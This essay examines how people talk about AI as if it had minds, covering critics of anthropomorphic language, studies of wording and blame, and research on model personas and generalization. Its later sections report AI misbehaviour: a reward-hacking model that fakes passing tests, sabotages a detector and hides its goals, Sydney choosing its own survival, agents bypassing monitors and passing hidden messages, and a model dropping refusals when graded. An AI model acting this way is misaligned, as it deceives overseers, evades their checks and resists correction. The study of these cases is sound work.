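Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, extend McDermott's complaint to companies, journalists and everyday speech. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie is a computing researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen. They object to words that credit a system with a mind, such as "reasoning", "recognize" and even "ignore", since only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. They also object to some words that describe communication. Saying that someone asked a chatbot a question and it "lied" implies that it understood the question and chose to deceive them. Bender and Inie also dislike sentences that present the system as the one acting, such as "ChatGPT helps the students", because they hide the people who build and use it.

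They suggest writing about what people use a system to do, and saying what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". This takes more work because the writer has to find out, for example, that students use ChatGPT to correct their grammar, instead of just writing that it helps them.

Researchers at Bielefeld University analysed 41,358 German sentences containing the word "AI" for *Narrative construction of "AI" through anthropomorphising language in German public discourse* (2026). Any count of human-like language depends on which expressions one treats as human-like, and people disagree about that. Jo Mackiewicz, who studied news writing, found that "needs" was the word most often paired with "AI", appearing 661 times, while "ChatGPT knows" appeared 32 times. Holistic News' *You Think AI Knows What It's Doing. That Illusion Can Be Dangerous* presents "AI needs large amounts of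 data" as careful, neutral language. But Bender and Inie's list of misleading phrases includes one about AI systems needing more power every year. Presumably they would answer that the systems don't need anything, and that companies choose to build and run them.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, makes the legal version of the argument. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) insist in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone* that AI systems are "products—not people". They collect headlines such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself" and argue that such language helps companies distance themselves from the harm their products do, including the deaths of some users. EPIC has drafted a model law that would make developers liable for unsafe chatbots, as the makers of other dangerous goods already are.

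Williams and Tobin-Miyaji also explain why a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is worth little. When the social network X briefly suspended Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, users asked it why and got inconsistent answers. Musk then wrote that the suspension was a dumb error and that Grok didn't know why it had happened. A Los Angeles Times contributor advises people in *The real danger of AI is treating it like a human* (2026) to stop asking a chatbot "Why did you say that?" and to ask "How was that generated?" instead. This is good advice if they ask the developer, because the chatbot will only generate another plausible answer.

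The claim that human-like words exaggerate what AI can do has become less convincing. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji write that language models merely produce the most likely output given their training data, and that AI is nowhere near as capable as the industry claims. The second point was hard to maintain by the autumn, when Alexander could point to an OpenAI model that had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. A reader who learns only that a model produces likely words may well underestimate it. Seeing AI as human-like also does not always mean rating it highly. In Cheng and colleagues' survey of metaphors, people's descriptions of AI became more human while the competence they implied fell.

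### The apology nobody made

A better example for the argument about blame comes from early January 2026, when news organisations were reporting that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of women and underage girls. Reuters asked xAI for comment and got the reply the company sent to almost everyone, "legacy media lies". Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, recounts that reporters then noticed a message from Grok's account on X expressing regret for an image of two young girls, calling it a failure in safeguards and saying that xAI was reviewing the matter. It read like a statement from the company, but Grok had generated it because a user asked for a "heartfelt apology".

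Reuters apparently mistook the message for a fuller answer and put it in its story, and other outlets adapted it. Newsweek said in its headline that Grok had apologised, and CNBC said in its headline that Grok was fixing lapses in its safeguards. The Guardian reported that xAI said it was working to improve its systems. xAI had issued no such statement, and Reuters later amended its story.

A real apology would have given reporters something to hold xAI to, and they could have asked a month later what the review had found. The generated apology committed nobody to anything, yet it made xAI look as if it had answered reporters when it had refused to. Parker Molloy, who collected the headlines, called this kind of framing a gift to technology companies.

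Even so, better verbs would not have prevented the mistake. The Guardian's sentence names the company, as Bender and Inie would wish, and doesn't describe the machine in human terms, but it is still false. Ball thinks the journalists saw what they expected to see, an official-looking statement from an official-looking account. They could be wrong about who had written the words without believing that Grok felt sorry.

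Sometimes the company suffers from such a mistake. In a copyright complaint against Google, the publishers Hachette and Cengage said that Google's Gemini model had "confirmed" that a novel by N. K. Jemisin was in its training data. As Ball points out, a person knows whether they have read a book, but a model has no list of its training texts to check. It might give the same answer about a book it had never processed. If Gemini could reproduce long passages of the novel word for word, that would be much better evidence.

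Calling AI a tool can also shift blame away from the company that made it. During the Grok affair, Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. That treats Grok as an instrument and its users as the culprits. The users surely deserved blame, but xAI had decided which requests Grok would carry out. IBM once told customers that computers do only what people tell them to, which leaves out the manufacturer just as "the AI decided" does.

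### Salvaggio and the "radical intentionalists"

After Coxon resigned in September 2026, the writer Eryk Salvaggio used the argument against people who fear AI. *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (Salvaggio, 2026) uses Dennett's distinction between the intentional stance and the design stance. A radical intentionalist thinks only explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are worth pursuing. Salvaggio's example is Coxon, who described the models that broke into Hugging Face as trying to understand how they would be graded. Coxon also complained that competition was making companies careless, but didn't ask how that competition had shaped the models, which Salvaggio finds telling.

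According to Salvaggio, this way of talking benefits the industry by making the machine accountable in place of the people who designed it, and by encouraging governments to regulate the product and leave the company alone. Chief executives can then publicly call for regulation of a kind their companies have lobbied against. EPIC's demand that the law treat chatbots as products is compatible with this criticism. Salvaggio is worried about rules that cover the finished model and ignore the decisions behind it, whereas a liability law reaches those decisions by making the company pay for the damage.

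Salvaggio's description fits few of his opponents exactly. Most of Coxon's warning was about the companies, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect dangerous aims to come from training, which developers carry out. Salvaggio also dismisses the slogan that AI systems are "grown, not built" too quickly. He replies that if this is so, it is because people are refusing to build and design them. But developers can't tell from the training procedure what a model has learned, and trying harder wouldn't make that easy. It would be safer to argue that developers are responsible for what they grow even if they didn't design it, just as a farmer who plants a vigorous weed next to a neighbour's field is responsible if it spreads.

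Salvaggio concedes that a strict design stance fails too. Some people who hold it treat a language model as completely predictable, or dismiss its output as meaningless because nobody means it. But text that opens an application or runs code has an effect in the world, whether or not there is intent behind it. They can also be too quick to assume that anyone who talks about a model's intentions has been fooled. Salvaggio often asks what a model is trying to do, and finds the question useful as long as someone then asks where the "trying" came from. Designers don't control every output, he writes, but they set the range of possible outputs and the conditions in which the system may act. This moderate position allows for aims that arise in training without anyone choosing them.

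### Does wording change what people believe?

Psychologists have good evidence that grammar can affect blame. In 2011 Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky had people read about a Mrs Smith who set fire to a tablecloth while reaching for her napkin. In one version "she toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". Readers of the first version blamed her more and held her liable for more of the damage. Critics of human-like language expect a similar effect with AI, where readers blame the company less if the sentence describes the harm as something the AI did.

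Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this view directly in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They recruited Americans without a background in computer science through an online platform, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Everyone read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Some read about language models, and others about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content, one in human-like language and one in plain language. In the human-like version about language models, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version has "the mechanisms behind them".

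Before and after reading, people answered questions that measured their opinions in 13 ways. To measure blame, Hou and colleagues described cases of harm, such as a restaurant chatbot that gives a customer wrong information about allergies, and had people rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. Other questions asked whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve and whether AI is good for society. The researchers then compared how much opinions changed among readers of the human-like version and readers of the plain one.

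They reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the data. The first hypothesis was that the wording made no difference, and the second was that it made a difference of some plausible size. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means that the data were seven times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Hou and colleagues treat anything below 3 as inconclusive, 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and more than 10 as strong.

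With both subjects combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect, by factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The exception, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. The table gives the main results, along with those for 97 people who instead read articles warning about the dangers of AI. Numbers above 1 favour no effect, and those below 1 favour an effect.

| Opinion | Human-like or plain wording | Before and after the dangers text |
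|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.67 | 4.83 |
| Responsibility of the developer | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| Responsibility of the AI system | 7.32 | 2.21 |
| Loss of human control | 7.14 | 1.47 |
| Replacement of human workers (combined) | 9.17 | 7.01 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 7.96 | 0.027 |
| Effect of AI on society | 8.21 | 0.000007 |

The evidence for language models alone is weaker. Seven measures favoured no effect, but the results for blame assigned to the AI system (2.8) and loss of control (1.9) were inconclusive. Changes in the blame rankings differed very slightly between the two versions, in the direction critics would predict. On a scale from 1 (most responsible) to 3, readers of the plain version moved the AI system 0.07 of a place towards less responsible, and readers of the human-like version moved it 0.01.

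Hou and colleagues included the text on dangers to check that a single reading could change opinions, and it did. Participants who read it rated AI's effect on society 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale and had less confidence in safety testing. Only these two of the 13 measures clearly changed, and neither concerns blame.

Concern about losing control may also have risen, although the table lists the result as inconclusive. Participants answered different questions before and after reading, and the later ones were harder to agree with. One early question was whether AI systems can influence people's opinions, and a later one was whether humans may become unable to turn them off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points after the dangers text, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four groups.

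People also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before reading and a different one afterwards, and GPT-5.4 counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that the dangers text led people to use more of these phrases, but their Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive on their own scale. The change of picture might also explain any increase by itself. It is therefore still unproven that frightening articles teach people to talk about AI as if it were human.

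None of the blame questions concerned events that people had just read about. Critics worry mostly about news stories in which "the AI" does the harm, and a smaller experiment tested one such story. For *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), researchers at the University of South Carolina gave 122 students a story about Dr. A.I., a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people were hospitalized and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the company that created the model was more prominent. The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

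The researchers concluded that making Dr. A.I. the agent reduced the company's share of responsibility, and that students with little experience of AI blamed the AI more when they read that version. But the average ratings barely differed, and the company's was slightly higher when Dr. A.I. was the agent (72 against 69). The researchers say averages mean little here because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. The effects appear in a statistical model that lets the influence of wording vary with experience, and they are only just significant. The experiment is weak evidence on its own, though it would be worth repeating with a few thousand people.

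In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues, including Bender, tested whether people trust products more when they are described in human-like language. They invented sixteen products in eight pairs, such as two AI tutors or two drone systems, and wrote a human-like and a plain sales pitch for each. The 954 participants chose between the two products in a pair, one with a human-like pitch and the other with a plain one. When asked which they would trust for their own use, they picked the human-like pitch 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51% to 49%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

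Human-like wording helped some products, including a pair of personal assistants. It helped one of the two legal services and hurt the other. The researchers ran so many comparisons that a few such results would probably appear by chance. In their comments, people seemed more interested in what could go wrong. One person, for example, would sooner trust AI to transport goods than passengers.

### What one sitting leaves open

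An experiment like Hou and colleagues' compares people who have read a few pages in one style with people who have read a few in another. Both groups have also spent years hearing that computers think and that chatbots know things, and 89% of this sample had used a chatbot. If such language works slowly, the way advertising might, most of its effect would have happened in both groups before the experiment began. To detect it, researchers would have to spend months changing what people read, or find a place where newspapers had changed their style.

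The results are also better at ruling out large effects than small ones. When Hou and colleagues assumed from the start that any effect of wording would be about half as big, the number of measures favouring no effect for language models fell from seven to two. They point out that a small shift could still matter if it reached a whole country. Their texts were also neutral explainers. They didn't test chatbots that say "I" and sound sympathetic, which may influence people far more than a journalist's choice of verbs does.

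There is some evidence on the other side. Bender and Inie mention research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than terms such as "decision support system". The name of the field may therefore influence readers more than the verbs in any one article. Neither experiment varied the name in a way that would test this.

So the effect might exist. But Bender and Inie state as fact that human-like language promotes misplaced trust and over-reliance, two years after their own experiment found no overall effect on trust. McDermott wanted researchers to show that a program understood something before saying that it did, and the same standard applies to claims about how words affect readers.

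### Responsibility in contracts and courts

In documents that assign duties, the wording matters whatever the public thinks. Suppose a state law gives people a right of appeal when "an AI makes a decision" about their housing benefit. A software company supplies a program that scores applications for fraud risk. A contractor sets the threshold at 70, and the benefits agency tells its staff to refuse everyone above it. An applicant scores 72 because of a typing error and loses her flat. Under that wording, the company, the contractor and the agency can each say that the AI made the decision. If the law instead identifies the agency as the decision-maker and requires the contractor to record and justify the threshold, she knows whom to appeal against and what to ask for.

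Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends that laws reserve "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal effects, and use verbs such as "score", "rank" and "classify" for the software. A rule would name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold it uses, instead of stating that AI verifies someone's identity. Software contracts need the same precision. If a contract only requires a system to "see an apple", it is hard to enforce because nobody can say when the supplier has broken it. Specifying the lighting and the permitted error rate gives the buyer something to test.

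Courts don't always need clear wording to see who is responsible. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay, arguing in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. At least one company, then, has tried to shift blame onto its software as critics describe. But not everyone will take a claim of that size to a tribunal, and clear wording helps those who don't.

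Changing the verb and naming the people responsible are different reforms, though critics often treat them as one. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji suggest writing "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" instead of "The chatbot changed its mind". The new sentence avoids implying that the chatbot has a mind, but it still doesn't name the company. A strict critic would object to "xAI released a chatbot that changes its mind", but that sentence does tell the reader which company is responsible.

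The argument that companies are responsible for their AI systems does not require those systems to lack aims. A dog has aims of its own, but its owner can still be responsible when it bites someone. In many places the owner's liability depends partly on whether they knew the dog was inclined to bite. Similarly, a court deciding what an AI company knew would want evidence of what its system tended to do, for instance that it had repeatedly bypassed the monitoring software to finish its tasks. If engineers had recorded only that the model "produced outputs", the company could more easily claim that it had no warning.

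## The view that talk of AI intentions is useful

Defenders of intentional language think that saying what a model wants can be a testable claim about its behaviour, and that people who refuse to make such claims will predict the model less well. They base their case on sentences like an engineer's note that a system "kept looking for a way round its monitor", which lets colleagues know what to watch for next time.

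### Wants without feelings

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, used to disagree with this view. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky about AI risk, which was never released. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all, and he doubted that it had any. He now thinks he offered little more than "layer-1" arguments, the ones people think of when they first consider a subject and that already have well-known answers.

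By October 2026 Gowers put the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%". Much of the change comes from how he defines the word. In a passage that Cheung quotes in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Gowers sets aside felt urges and counts as a want any "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" that a system has as a result of its training. He adds that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face have put the existence of such wants beyond reasonable doubt. Cheung, a blogger and amateur linguist, compares this to saying that a cat wants in because it is scratching at the door, without first settling what it feels.

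The definition is generous. Deep Blue's play over a whole game fulfils an aim, so by this standard Deep Blue wanted to win. "Basically 100%" therefore implies very little about danger, and Gowers doesn't use it as if it did. According to Cheung's summary, he breaks the probability of extinction by AI into three factors:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

Here W stands for AI having wants, K for those wants including our deaths, and A for the ability to cause them. If the first factor is close to 1, the result depends entirely on the other two, so someone who objects that a machine can't really want anything is disputing the only factor that makes no difference.

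Cheung goes further than the definition allows, though, by reasoning that a model trained with a reward is built to be good at getting the reward, and so wants the reward. One has to find out what a system ends up aiming at. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in a simple video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end, jumping over obstacles on the way. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the far end" had fitted the training equally well, but moving the coin showed that the first was wrong.

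### The lectern and the runner

Almost any object can be described as if it had desires. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett considered the lectern he was speaking from. One could say that it stays put because it is rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This description fits the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but it predicts only what everyone already knew.

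Attributing a goal to the CoinRun agent, by contrast, does help predict its behavior. Someone who knew only how Langosco and colleagues had trained it would have expected it to go for the coin, but someone who thought it was trying to reach the far end would have predicted that it would run past the coin and get over an obstacle it had never met. This suggests that, in general, an intentional description is useful when it predicts something that a description of the training does not. Saying that the lectern loves its spot fails this test, and so does any account of a model's desires that someone adjusts after each surprise until it fits.

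In *our response to seb krier on plan a*, the AI Futures Project defends taking the intentional stance towards AI systems as "useful and predictive", but it doesn't give an example of a prediction that came true. Experts at the leading companies also talk this way, but that is weak support, since AI researchers have used such words loosely before. McDermott's colleagues, for example, routinely wrote programs called UNDERSTAND. Boudry complains that the project assumes attributing drives is the only way to make sense of what AI systems do.

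The alternative is to reason from a model's training, but for language models this is often not enough. The project's reply calls a model's internal numbers an "uninterpretable pile", at least for now, and recommends that companies open their training code and some of their training data to outside audit. A commenter on *our response to seb krier on plan a* points out that, as companies do more training with rewards, the training records will not show how the resulting habits carry over to new situations, or whether the training favoured hidden scheming. Anyone who wants to know what a model will do in a new situation has to guess what it learned. One way is to guess at its aims, though that guess still has to be right.

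### Imitation instead of evolution

Pinker's side argues that machines lack the evolutionary history that made people ambitious, but the models were trained on writing by people who had that history. To predict the next line of a jealous letter or a general's memoirs, a model has to learn how jealous people and generals behave. Patterns that natural selection produced in humans can therefore reach a machine without any selection among machines.

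In *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Alexander describes how training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior much more broadly. Researchers trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. The model then began to behave like a 19th-century person in general, asserting for example that a woman's proper place is in the home. Writers who used these bird names often held such views about women, and the model had presumably learned the connection from their books.

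Saying that the model was acting like a 19th-century author is useful because it summarizes a fact about the training that is too big to use in any other form. Someone who knew only about the bird names would not have expected any opinions about women. They might have predicted those opinions, without any talk of characters, if they could survey everything the model had ever processed, but nobody can survey that much text.

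The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give a more literary version of the idea in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, an essay they first wrote for The Economist. They describe illiterate singers whom Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers could perform epics for hours without memorising them, by recombining stock characters, phrases and situations. Farrell and Shalizi think a language model does something similar with nearly everything people have written down, including mathematics and programming as well as tales of heroes. An agent then acts out the story, because its text can run commands. They reject the view of AI as a machine god and also the view of it as a "stochastic parrot", a critics' name for a system that strings words together without regard to meaning.

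On this account, a model could pick up scruples as well as ambition through imitation, so it would be odd to expect only the worst of human nature. Which of these human-like patterns the model shows depends on its later training and on the situation.

### A model as an actor

Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who also works at Google DeepMind, set out the best-known account of such imitation in *Role play with large language models* (2023), written with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. They proposed that a chatbot's talk of its beliefs and wishes belongs to a character that the underlying model is playing. They also warned against imagining the model as an actor with a settled personality of its own. A model can play a huge number of parts, and at any moment several characters may fit the conversation so far.

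They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and then answers yes or no. A chatbot can also say that it has thought of something, answer consistently and reveal the object at the end. But if you have it generate the last answer again, it may reveal a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. It had never settled on one. "It was thinking of a teapot all along" is therefore a false description, even though it sounds no bolder than many things people say about chatbots. (A model that first works through the problem in private text can write "teapot" there and stick to it, so this depends on the system.)

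Shanahan and colleagues applied the idea of role play to the Bing chatbot, Sydney, which had told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Science fiction has many computers that say such things, and the conversation invited Sydney to play one, so there is no need to suppose that it feared death. They did not find this very comforting, because a chatbot that plays a character bent on survival, and that can send emails or move money, may do what the character would do.

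Whether an AI is playing a role does affect how we should expect it to behave. The role can end with the conversation, whereas a creature that fears death would still fear it in the next one. This is why Microsoft's limit on the length of Sydney's sessions could work.

### Finding the character inside the network

Anthropic has since built much of its thinking about its own models on this idea. In *The persona selection model* (2026), its researchers Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first stage of training, and that the second stage selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. They suggest predicting what the chatbot will do by asking what that character would do. They leave open how completely the character accounts for the model's behaviour. The possibilities range from a network that simulates the Assistant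 and has no aims of its own to one in which something other than the Assistant has aims and plays the Assistant as a role.

Researchers have looked inside AI networks to test whether the characters readers perceive exist outside their imagination. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu, Lindsey and others had three openly available models play 275 roles and recorded the activity inside each network as it answered. They averaged the activity for each role to get a long list of numbers, treated each list as a point in space, and looked for the direction in which the points were most spread out. Roles that resemble the ordinary Assistant, such as consultant and analyst, lay at one end, and ghosts and hermits lay at the other.

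When the team pushed a network's activity away from the Assistant end, the model more readily took on other identities. When they kept the activity within its normal range, the model gave roughly half as many harmful answers to prompts that tried to get it to play a bad character, and it did about as well on tests of ability. Models also drifted away from the Assistant end without intervention in long conversations that resembled therapy or focused on the nature of AI, but they hardly drifted while programming.

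McDermott would probably have criticised the name "Assistant axis", which is more exciting than "direction 1". Researchers who ask a network to play ghosts and consultants will naturally label what they find in terms of such roles. But Lu and colleagues used the direction to change the network's behaviour in a way they could measure, which is the sort of evidence McDermott wanted.

### A model that learned to cheat

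The most striking evidence for this view comes from an experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task. In programming, for example, a model can make the test program quit early with the signal that normally means success, so every test seems to pass although none has run.

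MacDiarmid and colleagues began with a model that had only learned to continue text. In one version of the experiment, they trained it further on documents describing tricks for cheating on programming tasks. They then rewarded it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training of Claude, chosen because the tricks would work on them, and the model learned to cheat. Finally, they tested it in situations where they had never rewarded bad behaviour.

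In one test, the researchers asked the model to help code their own research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and the resulting detectors were only 65% as effective as normal ones. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. In one example, it reasoned that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals.

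They then repeated the training with one line added to the instructions, asking the model to cheat whenever it could because this would help the researchers understand their tasks. The model cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but it misbehaved 75–90% less elsewhere than it had without the line. Anthropic has since used the method, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude.

MacDiarmid and colleagues think permission makes such a difference because the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat also tend to lie and sabotage. Rewarding it for cheating therefore also strengthened the other habits of a character who cheats, and the model in effect came to see itself as a wrongdoer. If the instructions invite cheating, it is no longer a sign of bad character, just as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar.

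An earlier result fits this explanation. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning, when they hadn't asked for it. The model became nasty in general. As Alexander retells it, the model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The same code had no such effect when the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class.

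Both experiments satisfy the rule. "The model got rewards for cheating on programming tasks" describes Anthropic's training equally well with and without the extra line, so it gives no reason to expect a difference. An account of what the cheating implied about the model does give a reason, but so does another explanation. The extra line may have made cheating less surprising, so that the algorithm had less to change in the model and tied the changes it did make to that line. This explanation also fits the drop in misbehaviour, and it doesn't require the model to have a self-image.

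The numbers also come from a model that the researchers had taught to cheat, on tasks they had picked for being easy to cheat on. They show that cheating can spread into sabotage, but they don't measure how often this happens in the models people use.

### Weatherby and the villain

When Anthropic's researchers published the results, they quoted Edmund, the villain of *King Lear*, who asks why people call him "base" for being born out of wedlock and sets out to deserve the name. Leif Weatherby, a literary scholar at New York University, objected to the comparison in an October 2026 column in The New York Times, which La Nación published in Spanish as *Dejemos de hablar de la IA como si fuera humana*. He asked why, if AI models are computer programs, the experts talk about them as if they had souls.

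Weatherby doesn't always object to using human terms for animals and machines. He says that his dog loves him, without supposing that it loves as people do, and he might call a chatbot "you". He worries about a way of thinking that begins in AI research and spreads to headlines and policy. His examples include Amodei's description of OpenAI's agents as a fanatically devoted collective, and the excitement over "secret" messages that agents left for each other during the Hugging Face incident. As he describes it, some language models wrote text and others used it as prompts, which is what language models do. He suggests the messages were secret, if at all, only in that people at OpenAI hadn't realised their models could set up a message board.

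His account of the messages is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if the agents had exchanged recipes or urged each other to stop and tell a human, so it doesn't help anyone predict what they would write. His point about the staff at OpenAI is stronger, because their oversight was a human failure however one describes the models.

He also has a point about Edmund. If learning to cheat turns a model into a Shakespearean villain, it should behave badly wherever it gets the chance. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported on "Hacker Opus", a version of Claude they had deliberately trained on the worst tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it cheated on anything that looked like a test, but in evaluations that didn't involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused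 to help with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue" when someone urged it to.

The exception was that Qi and colleagues could get Hacker Opus to do the things it had refused to do if they told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. The description "it will do almost anything for a good mark when it believes someone is marking" fits this pattern well, unlike "it has become wicked", and a tester can use it to decide what to change next. Someone who thought only about the training could have guessed that habits from graded tasks would show up in other graded tasks, but would have had less reason to expect the model to drop its refusal to help terrorists for a good mark.

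So the better description still includes an aim, but a narrow one that depends on the setting and is little like Edmund's. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen something similar in 2025. After ordinary safety training on chat questions, their cheating model behaved well in chats but kept misbehaving in longer tasks with tools.

### Anthropodenial

Critics accused the primatologist Frans de Waal of anthropomorphism for much of his career. In his 1997 Discover magazine essay *Are We in Anthropodenial?*, he named the opposite mistake of refusing in advance to see characteristics that humans and animals share.

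One of de Waal's examples was Georgia, a chimpanzee at a research centre near Atlanta. When she saw visitors coming, she would fill her mouth with water from a tap, mingle with the other chimpanzees and wait, sometimes for minutes, until the visitors were close enough to soak. A strict behaviourist could say that she had learned to spray because people shrieked when she did. De Waal once caught her at it, pointed at her and told her in Dutch that he had seen her. He didn't think she understood the words, but she let some of the water drop and swallowed the rest. "She is planning a surprise" explains why she gave up, because she could no longer surprise him once he knew.

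De Waal argued mainly from descent. Chimpanzees and humans separated only a few million years ago, so when both behave the same way in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that similar processes cause the behaviour. Otherwise, evolution would have had to produce the same behaviour twice in close relatives by different means.

That argument doesn't apply to AI. A language model shares no ancestor with us, and it learned by copying what people write, so we would expect its words to resemble ours whatever goes on inside it. Anyone who accuses sceptics of anthropodenial about AI therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as a pattern inside the network that does the same job as its human counterpart, or behaviour in a new situation that copying wouldn't produce.

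But sceptics can still make the mistake de Waal described. A sceptic who hears that a model concealed its goals, and replies that machines can't conceal anything because they aren't human, has rejected the finding without examining it. Cheung points out that taking the comparison with people too literally can also mislead. No sensible person would go to enormous lengths to pass a stupid test, so one might wrongly assume that an AI agent wouldn't either.

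### How human assumptions narrow research

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common in work on language models and becoming more so. They accept that the terms are often useful, but they think five assumptions behind them lead researchers to overlook other ways of building and testing models.

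One assumption is that exams designed for people also test models well. A bar exam works for law graduates because someone who can answer its questions can usually also do things it doesn't test, such as noticing that a client has left something out. Those abilities go together in people. A model may have one without the other, so the same mark can mean something quite different, and predictions based on the human comparison often fail.

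So and colleagues find a similar problem in chatbot design. The chat window, the turn-taking and the artificial pauses for "thinking" all copy a conversation between friends, while only a small-print disclaimer mentions the differences. They want designers to make those differences as easy to notice as the similarities.

Ibrahim and Cheng also question whether models need to reason in ordinary language. It seems natural for a model to write out its steps in words, since a person would explain a solution that way. In 2024 researchers at Meta trained a model to feed its internal activity back into itself without turning it into words. On some logic puzzles that require trying several paths, it did better than a model that wrote out its steps, and it used fewer steps. Someone who assumes that reasoning happens in words might never have tried this.

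However, it would have a drawback. MacDiarmid and colleagues could tell that their model was planning to hide its goals because it had written the plan in English.

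## Why people see intention in what they cannot explain

Pinker and those who agree with him say that people who see ambition in a machine are projecting it. Psychologists can test part of this claim by showing people something that has no intentions and asking them what they see.

### A triangle with a bad temper

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice and asked the women to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 saw living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has planned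 to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

Heider and Simmel then asked another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar. They agreed because of how the shapes moved. The large triangle hits the small one more often than the small one hits back, and drives it against a wall. When a third group of 44 watched the film in reverse, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One was about Man, Woman, Evil and Fate, and another about a prisoner escaping execution.

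The cardboard triangles in Heider and Simmel's film had no intentions, but the people who moved them did. Heider and Simmel themselves described the scenes as fights and chases, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. A viewer who saw a chase had therefore understood the film. The experiment shows how little it takes for people to see intention, but not how often they are wrong to see it in things that move without anyone directing them.

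The word "projection" also fits this only loosely. The women recognised a type of person they knew about, and it seems unlikely that 35 of the 36 would have behaved like the large triangle themselves.

### Knowledge, control and company

People anthropomorphize some things much more than others. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that the tendency depends on what people know, how much they need to predict and control the thing, and how much they need company.

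People know more about people than about almost anything else, so they draw on that knowledge first to explain other things, especially things that look or move like a person. Young children reason about animals as if they were human, but do so less as they learn more about animals. The need for company is another reason people see minds in things. Lonely people are more inclined to see them in pets and gadgets, and people made to feel lonely in experiments describe their pets as more human.

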